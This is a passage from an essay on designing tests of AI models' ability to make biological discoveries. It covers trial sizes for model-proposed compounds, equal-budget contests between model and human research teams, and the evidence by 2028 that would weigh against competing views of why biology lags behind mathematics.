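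Each group would have to be larger still if some candidates were similar. If they come in families of five related compounds, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.5, each group has to be 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as large, or 219 candidates. Models could easily produce such families, because their ideas tend to resemble one another.

At $1,000 a test, 219 candidates would cost $219,000, which is not prohibitive. Epoch AI spent about as much on its attempts at Erdős problems. Anthropic's protein binder campaign tested far more than 219 designs, but it didn't test specialists' designs in the same assay for comparison. The closest thing to such a trial so far is the GPT-5 recipe project, in which plates that a model had scored low also produced good recipes.

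Even a clear result would show only how well the model predicts this assay, not how well it predicts success in patients.

### Equal budgets on an open question

The most realistic and most expensive test would compare teams of models, teams of scientists and mixed teams. Each team would have the same laboratory, budget and number of months to investigate one broad question, such as why ageing retinal cells clear less waste. Specialists would then judge the reports without knowing who wrote them, and another laboratory would try to repeat the main findings.

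If the speed of experiments limits progress, all the teams should get about equally far. If the models' abilities limit it, the models should do well at the analysis but accept a poor question or stick to their first explanation, and teams with scientists should win. The run-time version implies that models will keep up wherever a quick assay exists, while the training version implies that they will lag until developers train them on this kind of research. If biology is simply at an earlier stage than mathematics, models that lose the first contest should do noticeably better a year later.

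Si and colleagues compared their system with people, with mixed results. In the mathematics task, it scored 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% scored by the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. In the other task, its solution took 19.7 minutes, while the best human solution took 2.1. But the system and the people had unequal budgets for trying out ideas, and the 2.1-minute record came from a long public contest.

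Equal budgets may not lead to equal effort, since agents can stop with much of their budget unused. Researchers should therefore report how each team used its budget and what happens when the software makes a model continue.

Few laboratories could afford many teams, but eight could be enough for a clear result. If four model teams and four human teams had equal ability, the human teams would take the top four places by chance in only one of 70 contests on average, because there are 70 equally likely ways to fill those places. A mixed order would prove little. The result would also apply to only one question, and the models might do better on a different one.

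### What would count against each view by the end of 2028

The view that biology is only behind mathematics is the easiest to test, because it implies steady improvement. Anthropic could repeat its binder campaign on the same 15 targets with newer models. If the success rate did not rise over two years, and outside laboratories confirmed no more of the models' hypotheses than they had in 2026, it would be hard to maintain that biology is catching up. One failed trial of ripasudil would be much weaker evidence, since most drug candidates fail whoever proposes them.

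The view that a lack of verifiers explains the gap would be weaker if many groups connected frontier models to robotic laboratories and got only slightly better recipes, or if models correctly explained several diseases in fields where each explanation took a year to check. If models trained on laboratory results did no better on new biological problems than models without that training, that would be evidence against the claim that the lack of verifiers matters during training. If quick tests of thousands of the models' ideas found almost nothing, that would be evidence against the claim that it matters at run time.

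Critics of the models would have to concede some of their case if models repeatedly chose their own questions, abandoned a first explanation when the data contradicted it, and reached results that other laboratories confirmed. A single case could be due to luck or hidden guidance, as the argument over Anthropic's reverse transcriptases shows. High scores in the simulated rooms, when models are given no task or clue, would be weaker evidence against the critics. If a model trained only on older text reached an idea as new as Planck's, that would be much stronger evidence, provided nobody could find later material in its training data.

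If experiments and institutions limit AI's discoveries, models should help most in laboratories with fast funding and approvals arranged in advance. This explanation would look doubtful if those laboratories got no more out of the models than ordinary ones did, or if models still found little in existing public data.

Judging most of these forecasts will require records that begin before the results are known. METR has set up its data so that it can keep extending its series. A biological version could list every hypothesis a model proposes in a given project, with the date, and add the outcome of each test. If the list left out failures, a rise in announced discoveries might only mean that more biologists were using the models.
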